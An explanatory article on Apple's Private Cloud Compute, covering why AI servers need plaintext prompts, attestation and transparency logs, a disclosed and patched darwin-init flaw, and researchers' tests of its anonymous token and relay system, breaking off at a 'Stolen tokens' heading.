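# Apple Private Cloud Compute and AI servers designed without privileged operator access

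## Why cloud AI services can normally read what users send

Private Cloud Compute (PCC) is a fleet of servers Apple built to run the larger AI models behind Apple Intelligence, its AI features for iPhone, iPad and Mac. Smaller models run on the device. When a request needs a larger one, the device sends the request to a PCC server, or node. Apple's central claim is that nobody except the user can read the request there, including Apple's own staff. The companies that run most cloud AI services (the operators) promise less, because they have the technical means to read what users type.

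Apple announced PCC on 10 June 2024. On 24 October 2024 it published *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, along with a technical security guide, source code for some components, a kit for running a copy of the server software on a Mac, and rewards of up to $1 million for people who find ways through the protections. In June 2026 Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres, where the models run on NVIDIA chips. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the same requirements apply there, though the full set of protections was to be phased in over a summer preview.

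### Why the server needs the plain text

A language model does arithmetic on text. Software on the server splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a row of numbers for each token in a table. It multiplies those rows by the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, layer after layer, until it has a score for every token that could come next. It then picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, has about eight billion weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model.

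Each step of a language model's computation depends on the exact values of its input. Ordinary encryption turns text into ciphertext that looks random, so looking up an encrypted token would fetch the wrong row of the model's embedding table, and multiplying ciphertext by the model's weights would produce meaningless results. The server therefore has to decrypt the prompt before running the model. The readable prompt stays in memory while the model generates its answer, along with intermediate results for every earlier token, which the server keeps to avoid recomputing them.

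Messaging apps can avoid this problem because the company carrying the messages doesn't need to compute anything from them. In end-to-end encryption, as Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues describe it in *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024), the sender's device encrypts the message, the platform passes the ciphertext along, and only the recipient's device holds the secret key to decrypt it. The platform must not be able to learn anything about the content, not even its first letter or whether it contains a given word. In an AI service, the server is the recipient, and the model's answer depends on the whole prompt and usually reveals much of it. An operator that can read the answer therefore breaks the guarantee even if it never sees the prompt.

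Apple's June 2024 announcement, *Private Cloud Compute*, rules out complete end-to-end encryption because the model needs "unencrypted access to the user's request". It does describe the connection from the device to the node as end-to-end encrypted, which is accurate in that nothing between the two can read the request. The node then decrypts the request, and the privacy claim depends on what the node can do with it.

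There is one kind of encryption that permits arithmetic. Under homomorphic encryption the server adds and multiplies ciphertexts without decrypting them, and the user's device decrypts the result. When the security firm Trail of Bits reviewed Apple's announcement that same month, in Trail of Bits' *PCC*, it called the technique a big hope for the field that did not yet scale. Researchers have since made it much faster, but it remains far too slow for conversation:

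- Yu, Soto and colleagues (2026), in *Cachemir*, generate a token from an encrypted Llama-3-8B in just under 100 seconds on a graphics processor. At that rate a hundred-token reply, a short paragraph, takes close to three hours.
- You, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TurboFHE*, need 94.5 seconds for the same model to read an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens on one NVIDIA H100, and 25.3 seconds on eight. That is the reading alone, before the model writes anything.
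- Kanpak and Unat (2026), in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, keep the whole writing loop on the server, so that the user can go offline. GPT-2 small, a tiny model from 2019, then takes 4,630 seconds to process the prompt and 544 seconds for each token after it.

Most of the delay comes from bootstrapping. A ciphertext supports only a limited number of successive multiplications before the server must refresh it, and each refresh takes about 0.37 seconds on Kanpak and Unat's hardware. Each new GPT-2 token needs 1,072 refreshes, which take nearly 400 of the 544 seconds. The server must also process the entire vocabulary every time it picks a token, because the chosen token must stay hidden from it. In Kanpak and Unat's measurements, moving that choice to the user's device saved only 2.2% of server time per token, and the device had to stay online for 4.72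 hours to produce 16 tokens.

Another technique, multi-party computation, divides the work among several computers so that none of them sees the whole prompt. Yu and colleagues note that it needs either heavy traffic between those computers or an outside party that everyone trusts not to collude, and that it puts extra work on the user's device. The remaining way to keep a prompt from the operator is to run the model on the user's own device, but phones lack the memory and battery for the largest models. For now, a company that wants to offer a large model at normal speed has to let a server see the prompt.

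### Who can read it there

A phone encrypts a prompt to an ordinary AI service with TLS, the same encryption that secures HTTPS websites. TLS protects the prompt from eavesdroppers on the network, but it often ends at a load balancer, a machine at the edge of the data centre that decrypts incoming requests and spreads them over many servers. Apple gives the example of an engineer who ends up recording thousands of user requests while troubleshooting a load balancer.

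Logging systems behind the load balancer record errors and response times, which engineers need to keep a service running, but a new software version can accidentally start writing prompts into those records. During an outage, administrators can usually open a remote shell, a command line on the live server, often through a program called SSH. This is privileged access, the power to log in to a running machine, inspect its memory or load new code. An administrator who backs up a failing server may copy users' data along with everything else. Ransomware gangs routinely go after administrators' passwords because of this access.

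Most publicly reported leaks involve stored copies of conversations. Fortune (2025) reported that in January 2025 the security firm Wiz found a database of chat histories belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek open to the internet without a password. Malwarebytes (2025) described an unprotected database with 116 GB of live user logs from one company's three AI apps. The logs held prompts, as well as login tokens that an attacker could use to take over accounts. A larger leak involved Chat & Ask AI, an app that passes its users' questions to other companies' models. A researcher told 404 Media that a misconfigured database had given him access to 300 million messages from more than 25 million people. In each case, the company had stored conversations in a database that was left unsecured, so reading them required neither a dishonest employee nor a break-in to a running server.

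From July to November 2026, HD Moore and colleagues at the security firm Dragos tested the AI supply chain by sending about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained a fake secret, such as a password or the access key to an empty cloud account. According to Faisal (2026), in *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts*, each secret went to a single provider and only once, so any later attempt to use it showed which provider had leaked it. After strangers used planted secrets, Dragos concluded that intruders had breached three providers without the providers noticing. It also found that companies which resell access to models had looked at customers' prompts without authorisation, according to BagheeraAltered (2026), in *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them*. A user who deals with a reseller is also trusting at least one other operator,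 whose name the user may not know.

### Three kinds of promise

Operators respond to these risks with promises that vary considerably in strength. The weakest is a promise not to look at users' data, or not to misuse it. OpenAI, for example, states that it does not sell users' data or share ChatGPT conversations with advertisers. The company still holds the conversations and could share them, so this policy protects users only as far as OpenAI keeps its word or the law makes it do so. Outsiders generally cannot check such a promise because they cannot inspect the servers.

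An AI company's promise that few of its staff can read users' conversations depends on access controls. OpenAI limits access to a small number of authorised staff and contractors, for four purposes: investigating abuse or security incidents, giving support, handling legal matters, and improving models unless the user has opted out. It also logs each access. Anthropic's employees cannot open conversations by default, with exceptions for chats that users share as feedback and for reviews under the company's usage policy. According to Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*, the company may also still use conversations its safety classifiers flag, for instance to improve its safety models. Controls like these stop employees who are merely curious, and logs help catch dishonest ones. But the conversations remain readable, and the operator decides who may read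 them. Someone who steals an authorised person's login can read them too.

Apple promises that it has built no way to look at the requests PCC handles. The system's design is meant to provide this protection. The server software contains no tool that would let an administrator read a request, and the hardware runs only software that Apple has signed and approved for that node. Providers of end-to-end encrypted messaging make the same kind of promise. To break it, an operator has to change the system itself, because rewriting the privacy policy or authorising more staff would not be enough.

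A company that cannot open users' conversations must find other, less convenient ways to meet the needs for which OpenAI opens them. Trail of Bits also noted that Apple logs so little that its engineers may not notice when users' requests drift away from the model's training data and its answers get worse.

### How a phone can check a distant server

A promise about a system's design gives users little protection if the operator can secretly change the design. Apple could replace software that has no way to read user data with software that does, and a user's phone ordinarily couldn't detect the change. PCC addresses this problem with several standard computer security tools.

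A hash is a short fingerprint that a formula computes from a file of any size. With the formula SHA-256, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Even a small edit changes the whole hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. A measurement is a hash of the software that a server has loaded. If an engineer adds a line that copies prompts to a file, the measurement changes.

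The phone still has to check that a reported measurement is genuine. It does this with a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a private key can produce and that anyone can check with the matching public key. Apple signs each iPhone update, and the phone's signature check fails if somebody has tampered with the update. In attestation, the server's hardware signs a statement of its measurements and sends it to the phone. The phone checks the signature, compares the measurements with those it accepts, and encrypts the request to that server only if they match.

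If Apple kept the list of acceptable measurements private, it could add a version of the software that copies prompts and tell no one. PCC therefore uses a transparency log, a public list to which the operator can add entries but from which it cannot remove them unnoticed. If Apple added the prompt-copying version for one afternoon and then deleted it, anyone with a copy of the log from that afternoon could prove that an entry was missing. In a note the day after the announcement, the programmer Simon Willison compared the log to those that already exist for website certificates (Willison, 2024).

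Attestation depends on a key inside the hardware and on the company that certifies it, which together form the root of trust. If that company certifies false keys, careful checking will not help. For PCC's original servers that company is Apple, and Trail of Bits warned that attestation gives users only limited guarantees when Apple effectively owns the keys. On Google Cloud, the checks also use hardware from other vendors.

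The Google version also relies on confidential computing, which uses processor features to isolate a workload from the machine's host and encrypt its memory. An administrator at the cloud company who copies a protected machine's memory gets ciphertext. The data is unencrypted inside the processor, so the model can work on it without the enormous amount of computation that homomorphic encryption requires, but users must trust the processor.

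### The five requirements

Apple set PCC five requirements in 2024, and they still apply:

1. Stateless computation: a node uses personal data only to answer the user's request, shows it to nobody else, and keeps none of it once the response has gone back.
2. Enforceable guarantees: technical mechanisms must enforce the privacy promises, which therefore cannot depend on outside components such as a load balancer that decrypts traffic.
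3. No privileged runtime access: the system contains no interface through which Apple's staff could get around the protections, even during an outage, and no means of adding one to a running node.
4. Non-targetability: an attacker who wants one particular person's data must attempt a broad attack on the whole system, which somebody is likely to detect.
5. Verifiable transparency: outside researchers can inspect the server software and confirm that the servers handling real requests run that same software.

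Non-targetability is the least familiar of these, and Trail of Bits knew of no earlier use of it in machine learning. Apple contrasts it with a conventional cloud service, in which every application server holds a password to the entire user database. An intruder who takes over one server can look up any user, including people who have not used the service that day.

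## Servers with no administrator access and no stored user data

Three of Apple's requirements apply inside a single node: stateless computation, enforceable guarantees and no privileged runtime access. The original nodes are custom-built servers with Apple silicon, the chips Apple designs for its phones and Macs. They run a reduced operating system made from parts of iOS and macOS, and many of their protections already existed on the iPhone.

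### From power-on to the first request

When a node powers on, Secure Boot checks each layer of software before running it. Code fixed in the chip at manufacture checks Apple's signature on the first layer, which then checks the next, up to the core of the operating system. If somebody has altered a layer, its signature no longer matches and the node does not run it.

A program called darwin-init then prepares the node for work. According to *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), by the security firm Sentry, the program fetches the node's configuration, then downloads and installs signed packages containing PCC's operating system and services. After installing them, it restarts everything above the core of the operating system, and the node can start taking requests.

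The node runs only programs on a list called the trust cache, which Apple signs and approves for that particular node. The Secure Enclave, a separate security processor inside the chip, loads the list so that no one can change it while the node is running. If an intruder copied a program that searches memory for passwords onto the node's disk, the node wouldn't run it because it isn't on the list. Programs on the node also cannot generate new machine code while running, a technique web browsers use to speed up JavaScript. An intruder would therefore have to misuse software that Apple had already approved.

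Someone who swapped a model's weights could change its answers, so Apple protects models as well as code, using the same method that protects a Mac's system disk. The computer hashes small pieces of the data, then hashes groups of those hashes, and repeats this until a single hash covers all the data, including every weight.

### What happens to a request

In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) reverse-engineered the PCC software on iPhones and Macs. They found that when a user asks for a summary of text in the Notes app, for example a letter from a hospital, the text goes to PCC, while proofreading or rewriting the same text happens on the device. The device makes this choice in the background, and users have no setting that limits Apple Intelligence to local models.

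The phone encrypts the request, then encrypts the request key so that only nodes the phone has checked can recover it. To recover the request key, each node needs its own private key, which stays in the Secure Enclave. Apple designed the Secure Enclave so that nobody can copy or extract that private key. An engineer who saved the encrypted request on its way through the data centre could not decrypt it on another machine.

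On the node, one process handles incoming data first, in a separate area of memory from the software that runs the model. Attackers often send malformed data to corrupt a program's memory and take control of it, and this separation limits how far such an attack can spread. Apple also wrote the software that controls and dispatches requests in Swift, a language that prevents many memory errors. The chip also attaches short cryptographic codes to memory addresses, which makes it harder for an attacker to substitute false addresses.

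The model now reads the letter in plain text and writes the summary. After the node returns the answer, the inference process, which runs the model, deletes the request's data. Fragments may remain in memory by mistake, so Apple periodically recycles the memory areas used for user data. In the Google Cloud version, Apple replaces the shared inference software after a short time for similar reasons.

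The last safeguard takes effect when the node reboots. The Secure Enclave encrypts the writable part of the disk with random keys that it never saves, and it generates new keys at each reboot. If a bug had caused the node to write the hospital letter to disk, a reboot would make the letter unreadable, even to someone who removed the disk. Until then, software on the node could still read it, so this protection depends partly on how often nodes reboot.

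Cryptography therefore protects the beginning and end of this process better than the middle. Signatures and hashes control which software starts, the private key controls which machine can open the request, and leftover files become unreadable once the old disk keys are lost. Apple's staff would have to break the encryption, defeat the chip or sign different software to get around any of these protections.

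Deletion after each response depends on the software working as intended. The node has the user's request in plain text, and no encryption scheme can force it to discard every copy. Dittmar and colleagues write that deletion "must be implemented in software". If Apple shipped a release with a bug that kept old requests in memory, every signature would still verify, because Apple would have signed the faulty release. Apple uses the phrase "enforceable guarantee" for the limits on code, the protection of keys and the erasure of the disk, but describes deletion after a response simply as something the inference process does.

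Some outside evidence comes from Dittmar and colleagues, who built a tool to send their own prompts to PCC and ran experiments from December 2025 to early March 2026. The answers did not depend on earlier prompts, as expected if the service neither remembers a user's chats nor adapts to them. But a node that secretly saved every request would have given the same answers, so the result is weak evidence of deletion. Testing for hidden copies requires inspecting the server software.

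### Conversations that continue

Apple promised in 2024 that a node would keep a user's data only until it returned the response. This works well for a single summary but less well for a conversation. If the user asks five follow-up questions about the hospital letter, a node that keeps nothing has to receive the letter and the earlier exchanges again each time, so it processes the letter six times in all. A server that keeps the conversation between questions avoids much of this work.

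PCC now has a component, the Multi-Turn Agent, that carries limited information over from one request to the next. It handles conversations and the use of tools over a persistent connection, "with bounded cross-request state", according to the front page of Apple's security guide as reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026). ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' published documents, captured this much longer version of the page on 7 July 2026. Some of the features on it may be older, since the previous version linked to a separate list of topics.

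This conflicts with the 2024 promise if each question counts as a separate request. The simplest way to reconcile them is to treat the whole conversation as one request that ends when the connection closes. The node could then delete everything at the end, but the hospital letter might stay in its memory between questions. An attacker who took over the node during that time could find more than under the original design.

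Apple's one-line description says that the service keeps data within a bound but gives no figure, so the limit could be one minute or one day. It also doesn't say whether the limit applies to time, to the amount of data or to both. Apple has not changed its requirement that the service be stateless, so "stateless" now has to cover a service that keeps data for a while.

A component called PCC Agent runs on one node and calls tools on others, so information from a request may reach several machines, each of which has to delete its copy. The phone does not check all of these machines itself, because nodes can check one another's attestations on its behalf.

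PCC also now handles more kinds of data. It can write descriptions of home security camera recordings, generate images and produce speech. Video files are complicated, and the programs that decode them are a common source of security bugs, so Apple decodes them in a separate worker process, isolated from the software that uses the pictures. Every new application still adds code that must not keep or leak the data it receives.

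Some tools need information from servers outside PCC's protected area. For these, Apple lists private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique that lets a node fetch a record from a database without revealing which record it fetched. For example, if a user asks what building is in a photograph, the node could look up the building without leaving the outside server any record of which one it was.

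### What Apple's engineers cannot do

To meet its requirement of no privileged runtime access, Apple left out or restricted the tools that administrators normally use:

- There is no remote shell.
- There is no interactive debugger, which would let an engineer pause a program and look through its memory. Staff cannot turn on Developer Mode either, and the tools that debugging requires are missing.
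- There is no general-purpose logging system, through which a program could write whatever text it liked into a record that leaves the node.
- Only logs and metrics that Apple has specified in advance and reviewed can leave the node, in a fixed structure.

If summaries start failing, the PCC engineer on duty sees only the metrics that Apple chose in advance, perhaps an error count for each node. If those metrics don't explain the problem, the engineer can propose another for a later release but cannot add it to the failing node.

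Engineers can still diagnose faults. The 2026 guide's topic list, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, includes "privacy-aware management, observation, and debug capabilities". These capabilities are compatible with the absence of an interactive debugger as long as debugging information passes through the same restrictions as other data leaving the node, which means much depends on the program that applies those restrictions.

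That program, splunkloggingd, filters logs so that they do not accidentally disclose user data. Apple included it in the source code released in October 2024, which covers a small part of the system. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, listed the whole release at 1.49 MB in April 2025.

### What Apple can still do

Apple still runs the fleet, and running it requires a good deal of control:

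- Apple can release new software. It writes and signs every version, and a new one could add a metric or keep data for longer. Users' devices would accept the change once Apple had entered the release in the public log. Apple keeps the same control over PCC software in Google's data centres.
- Apple can set configuration. Nodes read settings when they start, and Apple can change some settings while they run.
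- Apple can distribute assets, meaning files that nodes download from the cloud, such as models.
- Apple can route traffic. Its load balancers choose which nodes to offer to a user's device.
- Apple can switch off a node or reboot it. It can also refuse service to a device by blocking the credential that the device needs to use PCC.

Configuration is the hardest of these powers for outsiders to assess. The ban on privileged access stops staff from loading new programs into a running node, but a setting can change what an approved program does. For instance, a program might have two levels of logging and a setting that selects one of them, and its code, and therefore its hash, would be the same at either level. The 2026 guide has an appendix on the programs whose configuration can change at runtime, which gives researchers a place to start.

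*The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026) argues that an attestation measurement matching the public log does not show that the release obeys a particular privacy rule. Someone still has to work out how each program, model, setting and data file affects what happens to a request.

Dittmar and colleagues found that the live PCC service apparently skipped a check that appears in Apple's published code. Each device has a long-lived credential showing that it may use PCC, and the code includes a check of the credential's signature. The researchers overwrote the signature with zeros and sent a request with an otherwise valid single-use token, and the node still answered. This did not expose anybody's data, and an outsider would still have needed a valid token. However, researchers have to test the running service as well as read the code, because the two can differ.

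### CVE-2026-20685

The most serious test of these restrictions so far came from a flaw in the start-up program, darwin-init (CVE-2026-20685). Drinor Selmanaj, the founder of Sentry, found it using the copy of the server software that Apple provides to researchers. Apple paid him $150,000. The smallest reward for a PCC flaw was $50,000 when the programme opened, SecurityWeek reported.

Darwin-init did not properly check where the files in a downloaded package would be written. According to Sentry, someone who controlled a node's configuration could use a malicious package to write files as root, the account with full administrative rights. These files were written before the services that enforce the node's normal protections had started, and they were still there when the node went into service. Apple's published source code contained a function for validating this part of the configuration,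 but the function was empty.

Selmanaj demonstrated an attack that changed the settings of splunkloggingd, the program that filters outgoing logs. The node then sent its telemetry, the technical records that operators use to monitor their machines, to a server under Selmanaj's control. The trust cache should have blocked a new program, but splunkloggingd was already approved, and the attack used it to send out information that Apple had meant to keep inside.

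Belfiore (2026), in *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple*, for the French technology site Clubic, accurately reported that the researcher had diverted "data linked to AI requests" to his own machine, but readers could easily take this to mean the users' prompts themselves.

The demonstrated leak exposed information about requests, but not the text of prompts or answers. Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes* lists the exposed fields, which include the app identifier, task type, request identifier, information about groups of devices, token counts and response times. In the case of the hospital letter, an attacker might have learned that somebody using Notes had sent a text of about 800 tokens. Apple's source code marks some of this information as unsuitable for public logs.

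Selmanaj ran the attack only on test requests in Apple's research environment, so it exposed no real user's prompts or metadata. In MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation when it assessed the flaw on 18 May 2026. Because the attack could write files as root, an attacker with more time might have found other approved programs to misuse, but the demonstration does not show whether any of them would have given access to prompts.

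Apple's description is much shorter than Sentry's and sounds milder. In the same record, Apple wrote that an attacker "in a privileged network position may be able to leak sensitive information", and attributed the problem to the handling of file paths. The two accounts are compatible, since Apple described the possible result and Sentry explained how to get there. But Apple did not mention root access, the redirected telemetry, or the attacker's ability to alter files on the node.

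Cyber Security News attributes the severity score of 6.5 out of 10 to Apple, but the record in MITRE's database shows that CISA added it. CISA rated the effect on confidentiality as high and the effect on integrity, meaning the attacker's ability to alter data, as none. The integrity rating is hard to reconcile with an attack that writes files as root.

To use the flaw, an attacker needed control over what a node received while starting up, so an outsider could not have done it just by sending a prompt over the internet. That points to someone inside the data centre's network or with authority over the node's configuration, such as Apple's own staff or an intruder who has stolen their access. The ban on privileged access is supposed to stop these people.

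A user's phone would not have detected the altered logging settings. According to Cyber Security News's summary of Sentry's findings, attestation confirmed that the node had the approved software and packages, but did not cover files on the writable part of the disk that could affect how those programs behaved. The phone would therefore have sent its request to the altered node just as it would to a clean one.

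Apple fixed the flaw in PCC release 5E290.3 by improving the validation of file paths, which blocks this way of planting files on a node. Apple's entry in the public record does not mention a separate change to bring the writable files under attestation.

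## Keeping the operator from picking out one user's requests

A node's protections leave few ways to read a request, but Apple assumes that somebody may eventually get past them. For example, it plans for an attacker with physical access to a node who can defeat some of the chip's security and extract data while the node is processing it. A node altered through the darwin-init flaw would also have passed the phone's checks. Someone who wants a particular journalist's requests therefore needs only one compromised node among thousands, as long as they can steer those requests to it.

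Apple's non-targetability requirement is meant to prevent this steering. Trail of Bits noted that it also limits the damage from hardware leaks. An attacker who finds a way to read a chip's memory gets the data of whoever happens to be using that node.

Non-targetability means that an attacker cannot choose a victim in advance. It differs from confidentiality, which means that outsiders cannot read a request, and from anonymity, which means that someone who reads a request cannot tell who sent it. For example, a node might summarise a hospital letter with the patient's name at the top. The letter is not anonymous to that node, and if an attacker controls the node, the letter is not confidential either. Non-targetability still holds if the attacker could not have directed that patient's letter to the node.

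Apple also has to turn away people who aren't entitled to use PCC. Most online services do this with a login, which attaches the user's identity to every request. PCC instead checks entitlement in a separate step from handling requests.

### From the device to the node

PCC does this with digital tickets called tokens, which have nothing to do with the pieces of text that a language model processes. A request takes the following route:

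1. The device connects to Apple's Identity Service and proves that it is an Apple device entitled to use PCC. The service signs a long-lived eligibility token, which Apple calls a Token Granting Token.
2. The device sends the eligibility token to Apple's Token Granting Service through a relay that another company runs. The service checks the token and signs a batch of one-time tokens.
3. The device asks for nodes, and Apple's load balancer offers it a small part of the fleet. The device checks those nodes' attestations.
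4. The device encrypts the prompt and the eligibility token for those nodes, attaches a one-time token outside that encryption, and sends everything through the relay.
5. Apple's gateway checks the one-time token and passes the request to a node.
6. The node decrypts the request, checks the eligibility token, runs the model and returns the answer.

In *Too Private to Tell*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) traced this exchange on a Mac mini. The Mac tried to keep about 50 one-time tokens in stock. These generally expired after about 12 hours, while the eligibility token lasted several days. Apple limits how many one-time tokens each eligibility token can obtain, so it can ration the service without knowing who is using it.

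### Signing a token without seeing it

The Identity Service can identify each device that asks it to sign a token. With ordinary signatures, Apple could record each token alongside the device's identity and recognise the token later. Apple avoids this with blind signatures, in which the device disguises the token before sending it for signing and removes the disguise afterwards.

In the RSA signature system, the signer publishes two numbers, n and e, and keeps a third, d, secret. The signature on a number m is the remainder when m^d is divided by n. Anyone can check the signature by raising it to the power e and taking the remainder again, which gives back m. To get a blind signature, the device picks a random number r and sends m × r^e instead of m. The signer raises this to the power d, which turns r^e back into r, and returns m^d × r. The device divides by r to get a normal signature on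 m, which the signer never saw.

Real keys have hundreds of digits, but the same steps work with small numbers. Suppose n is 33, e is 3 and d is 7, and the device wants a signature on the number 5. It picks r = 2 and computes 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 33. The service raises 7 to the seventh power and returns the remainder, 28. The device divides 28 by r to get 14. This signature is valid because 14³ is 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5. The service has seen only 7 and 28. When 5 and 14 turn up later, it can't use its records to match them to this request, because some value of r would connect them to practically any number it has signed.

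The disguise is useless if the number inside the eligibility token identifies the device. Zhou and colleagues could not establish how devices generate this number, but suspected that device information might go into it. If so, someone who knew how the number was generated might be able to recognise a token, though the researchers did not show that anyone can.

Apple uses blind signatures for the one-time tokens too. Zhou and colleagues suspect that Apple added these tokens because an eligibility token that stays the same for days could be used to identify a user. The gateway sees a different one-time token with each request.

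### The relay

Even if tokens carry no names, a user's home IP address could still link requests to them. Requests therefore pass through relays run by Cloudflare and Fastly before reaching Apple. These companies can see the device's address but cannot decrypt the message, while Apple can decrypt the message's outer layer but sees only the relay's address. Devices contact the Identity Service directly, since it has to identify them anyway.

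PCC uses a variant of the protocol in the IETF's *Oblivious HTTP*, an internet standard from January 2024. Cloudflare says the protocol is meant to keep a request from being linked to the client's identity or to the same client's later requests. An ordinary encrypted proxy would also hide the device's IP address, but the device would have to open a new connection for every request to stop the server from linking the requests, which is slow.

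This protection depends on the relay company and Apple keeping their records apart, because they could match addresses to requests by comparing when messages passed through. *OpenPcc* (2026), a proposal for a similar system on commercially available hardware, copies the arrangement and notes that an attacker must compromise both the relay and the node to connect a query with an IP address. The blind signatures, by contrast, still work if all of Apple's services pool every token they have seen.

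A dishonest server could also give one device an encryption key that no other device receives, and then recognise that device by its key. The standard requires services to guard against this. According to a forum post, *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, Apple does so by publishing its advertised keys in its transparency log, where outsiders could spot a key meant for one user.

The information is divided up as follows:

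| Party | Receives | Does not receive |
|---|---|---|
| Identity Service (Apple) | Device's identity and IP address | Finished eligibility token; any request |
| Relay (Cloudflare or Fastly) | IP address; time and size of each message | Prompt; tokens |
| Token Granting Service (Apple) | Eligibility token and how often the device uses it | Device's identity; IP address; finished one-time tokens |
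| Gateway and load balancer (Apple) | One-time token; which model the request needs | Device's identity; IP address; prompt; eligibility token |
| Node | Prompt; eligibility token; probably the one-time token | IP address; user's account |

The user's name can still reach the node inside the prompt, as in the hospital letter.

### Spreading requests over the fleet

Apple uses a method it calls "target diffusion" to keep attackers from steering requests to particular nodes. The tokens and the relay hide the user's identity from the load balancer, so it cannot pick special nodes for that user. The user's device also encrypts each request for only a subset of the nodes. The load balancer suggests the nodes most likely to be ready, and the others cannot decrypt the request.

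Apple's 2024 announcement doesn't give the size of the fleet or the subset, so these figures are illustrative. Suppose there are 10,000 nodes, the load balancer offers 50 of them for each request, and every node is equally likely to be on the list. An attacker who controls one node could decrypt 50 in 10,000 requests, or 0.5%. If the attacker controls 100 nodes, the chance that a list contains none of them is about 0.99^50, or 60%, so the attacker could decrypt about 40% of requests.

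An attacker with 100 compromised nodes could decrypt about 40% of requests, but would need copies of them. Although 50 nodes can open each request, only one normally receives it, so the compromised nodes would receive only about 1% of the traffic. The attacker would have to copy the other 39% elsewhere in the data centre, for instance at the load balancer. If each list had five nodes instead of 50, the same 100 compromised nodes could decrypt only about 5% of requests, but the device would have fewer alternatives if those five were busy.

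Target diffusion doesn't guarantee that a particular user's requests will never be encrypted for a compromised node. In the example with one compromised node and lists of 50, a user who sends 139 requests has a slightly better than even chance of having at least one encrypted for that node. The attacker cannot choose the user or the request.

PCC's newer features change both the chance that a compromised node sees a user's data and how much it sees. If a conversation through the Multi-Turn Agent stays on one node, fewer nodes handle the user's data, but a compromised node would see the whole conversation rather than one question. PCC Agent has the opposite effect because it spreads the work over several nodes. If five nodes each handle part of a request, the chance that a compromised node sees some of it is about five times as high as with one node.

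Target diffusion also does nothing about software on every node that selects users by what they write.

### Auditing the choice of nodes

An attacker who controlled both a node and the load balancer could decrypt every request by putting that node on every device's list. Apple says it addresses this by making the selection of nodes "statistically auditable", but its announcement does not specify who audits the selection or how.

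One way would be to collect the lists that many devices receive and count how often each node appears. In the illustrative fleet, an honest node would appear on about five of every thousand lists, so a node that appeared on all thousand would stand out.

A more cautious attacker might only double a node's share, from five lists in a thousand to ten. Chance alone would give about 300 of the 10,000 honest nodes ten or more appearances in a thousand lists, so the compromised node would be hard to find among them. With 100,000 lists, an honest node would appear about 500 times, give or take a few dozen, and a node with 1,000 appearances would stand out. An auditor therefore needs data from many devices, and also needs to know how the load balancer determines which nodes are ready, because even an honest load balancer will select some nodes more often than others.

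According to Apple, Mac users can export a report of the requests their computer has sent to PCC in the last 15 minutes or seven days. If these reports include the nodes offered for each request, volunteers could pool their reports.

### Tests of the token system

Dittmar and colleagues tested how far Apple's devices and servers follow this protocol. Their reverse engineering of the shipped software, which outsiders cannot rebuild from source code, showed that the devices do use the published protocol. Then they changed the tokens stored on a Mac and watched how Apple's servers responded:

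- They replaced the eligibility token, the one-time tokens, or both with tokens from another Mac. PCC worked in all three cases, although Apple's documentation said that the node verified that the two kinds of token belonged together.
- They restored a used one-time token from a backup and sent it again. The same token worked between two and five times before the servers refused it. To rule out a connection that had stayed open, the researchers restarted the Mac and invalidated its eligibility token.
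- They changed the stored expiry date on old one-time tokens so that the Mac would use them. The servers refused these.
- They replaced the whole eligibility token with zeros, and the request failed. The node did accept a token when they overwrote its type and number along with its unchecked signature.

Zhou and colleagues found a likely explanation in Apple's published code for the seemingly missing signature check. The node performs the check, but a setting called enforceTGTValidation is off by default, so a token that fails does not stop the request. Apple could presumably enforce the check without writing new software.

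The reuse of one-time tokens may also have a mundane cause. To refuse a used token, the gateway must keep a record of every token it has accepted until that token expires. If several gateway machines keep separate records and compare them only occasionally, a token could work once at each machine. Dittmar and colleagues note that invalidating used tokens is difficult, but they did not establish why Apple's servers were slow to do it.

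These weaknesses affect Apple's control over who uses PCC and how much, but none of them lets anyone read another person's prompt. Reusing a one-time token would reveal to the gateway that two requests came from the same device, but an unmodified device has no need to reuse one.

The researchers also tested the limits on use, because they needed many requests to measure the quality of Apple's model. Each eligibility token allowed about 1,000 requests a day, and a device could fetch six eligibility tokens in a row before Apple stopped issuing them. A separate check sometimes disabled a token for one to two months, in one case after only 400 consecutive requests in a day. In their conference slides, Dittmar and colleagues report sending more than 40,000 requests with more than 60 eligibility tokens.

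### The finding that affects privacy

The one-time tokens differ from the standard design in a way that affects privacy. In the standard design, each token contains a random number, but Apple's devices compute this number as the SHA-256 hash of the eligibility token followed by a random value called a salt. Anyone who has the eligibility token, the salt and the one-time token can repeat the calculation to confirm that the two tokens belong together. They can do this for several requests to tell which ones came from the same device.

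Apple's code suggests that the salt is there to help catch abuse by showing whether a one-time token came from a particular eligibility token. Dittmar and colleagues concluded that only the node processing the request receives all three parts, which reduces the risk. The gateway sees the one-time token but not the salt or the eligibility token.

A compromised node could group a user's requests even without the salt. The device puts the same eligibility token inside every request until it gets a new one, usually after several days, so two requests with the same token almost certainly came from the same device. If one of them contains the user's name, the attacker can link the others to that name. The salt also lets the attacker connect these requests with the one-time tokens that pass through the gateway. Neither the eligibility token nor the salt lets the attacker steer the user's next request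 to a compromised node, so the harm is to anonymity and is limited to requests that compromised nodes can decrypt.

Dittmar and colleagues reported all their findings to Apple before submitting the paper. Apple acknowledged the reports and clarified its documentation, but did not change the protocol or the checks.

### Stolen tokens

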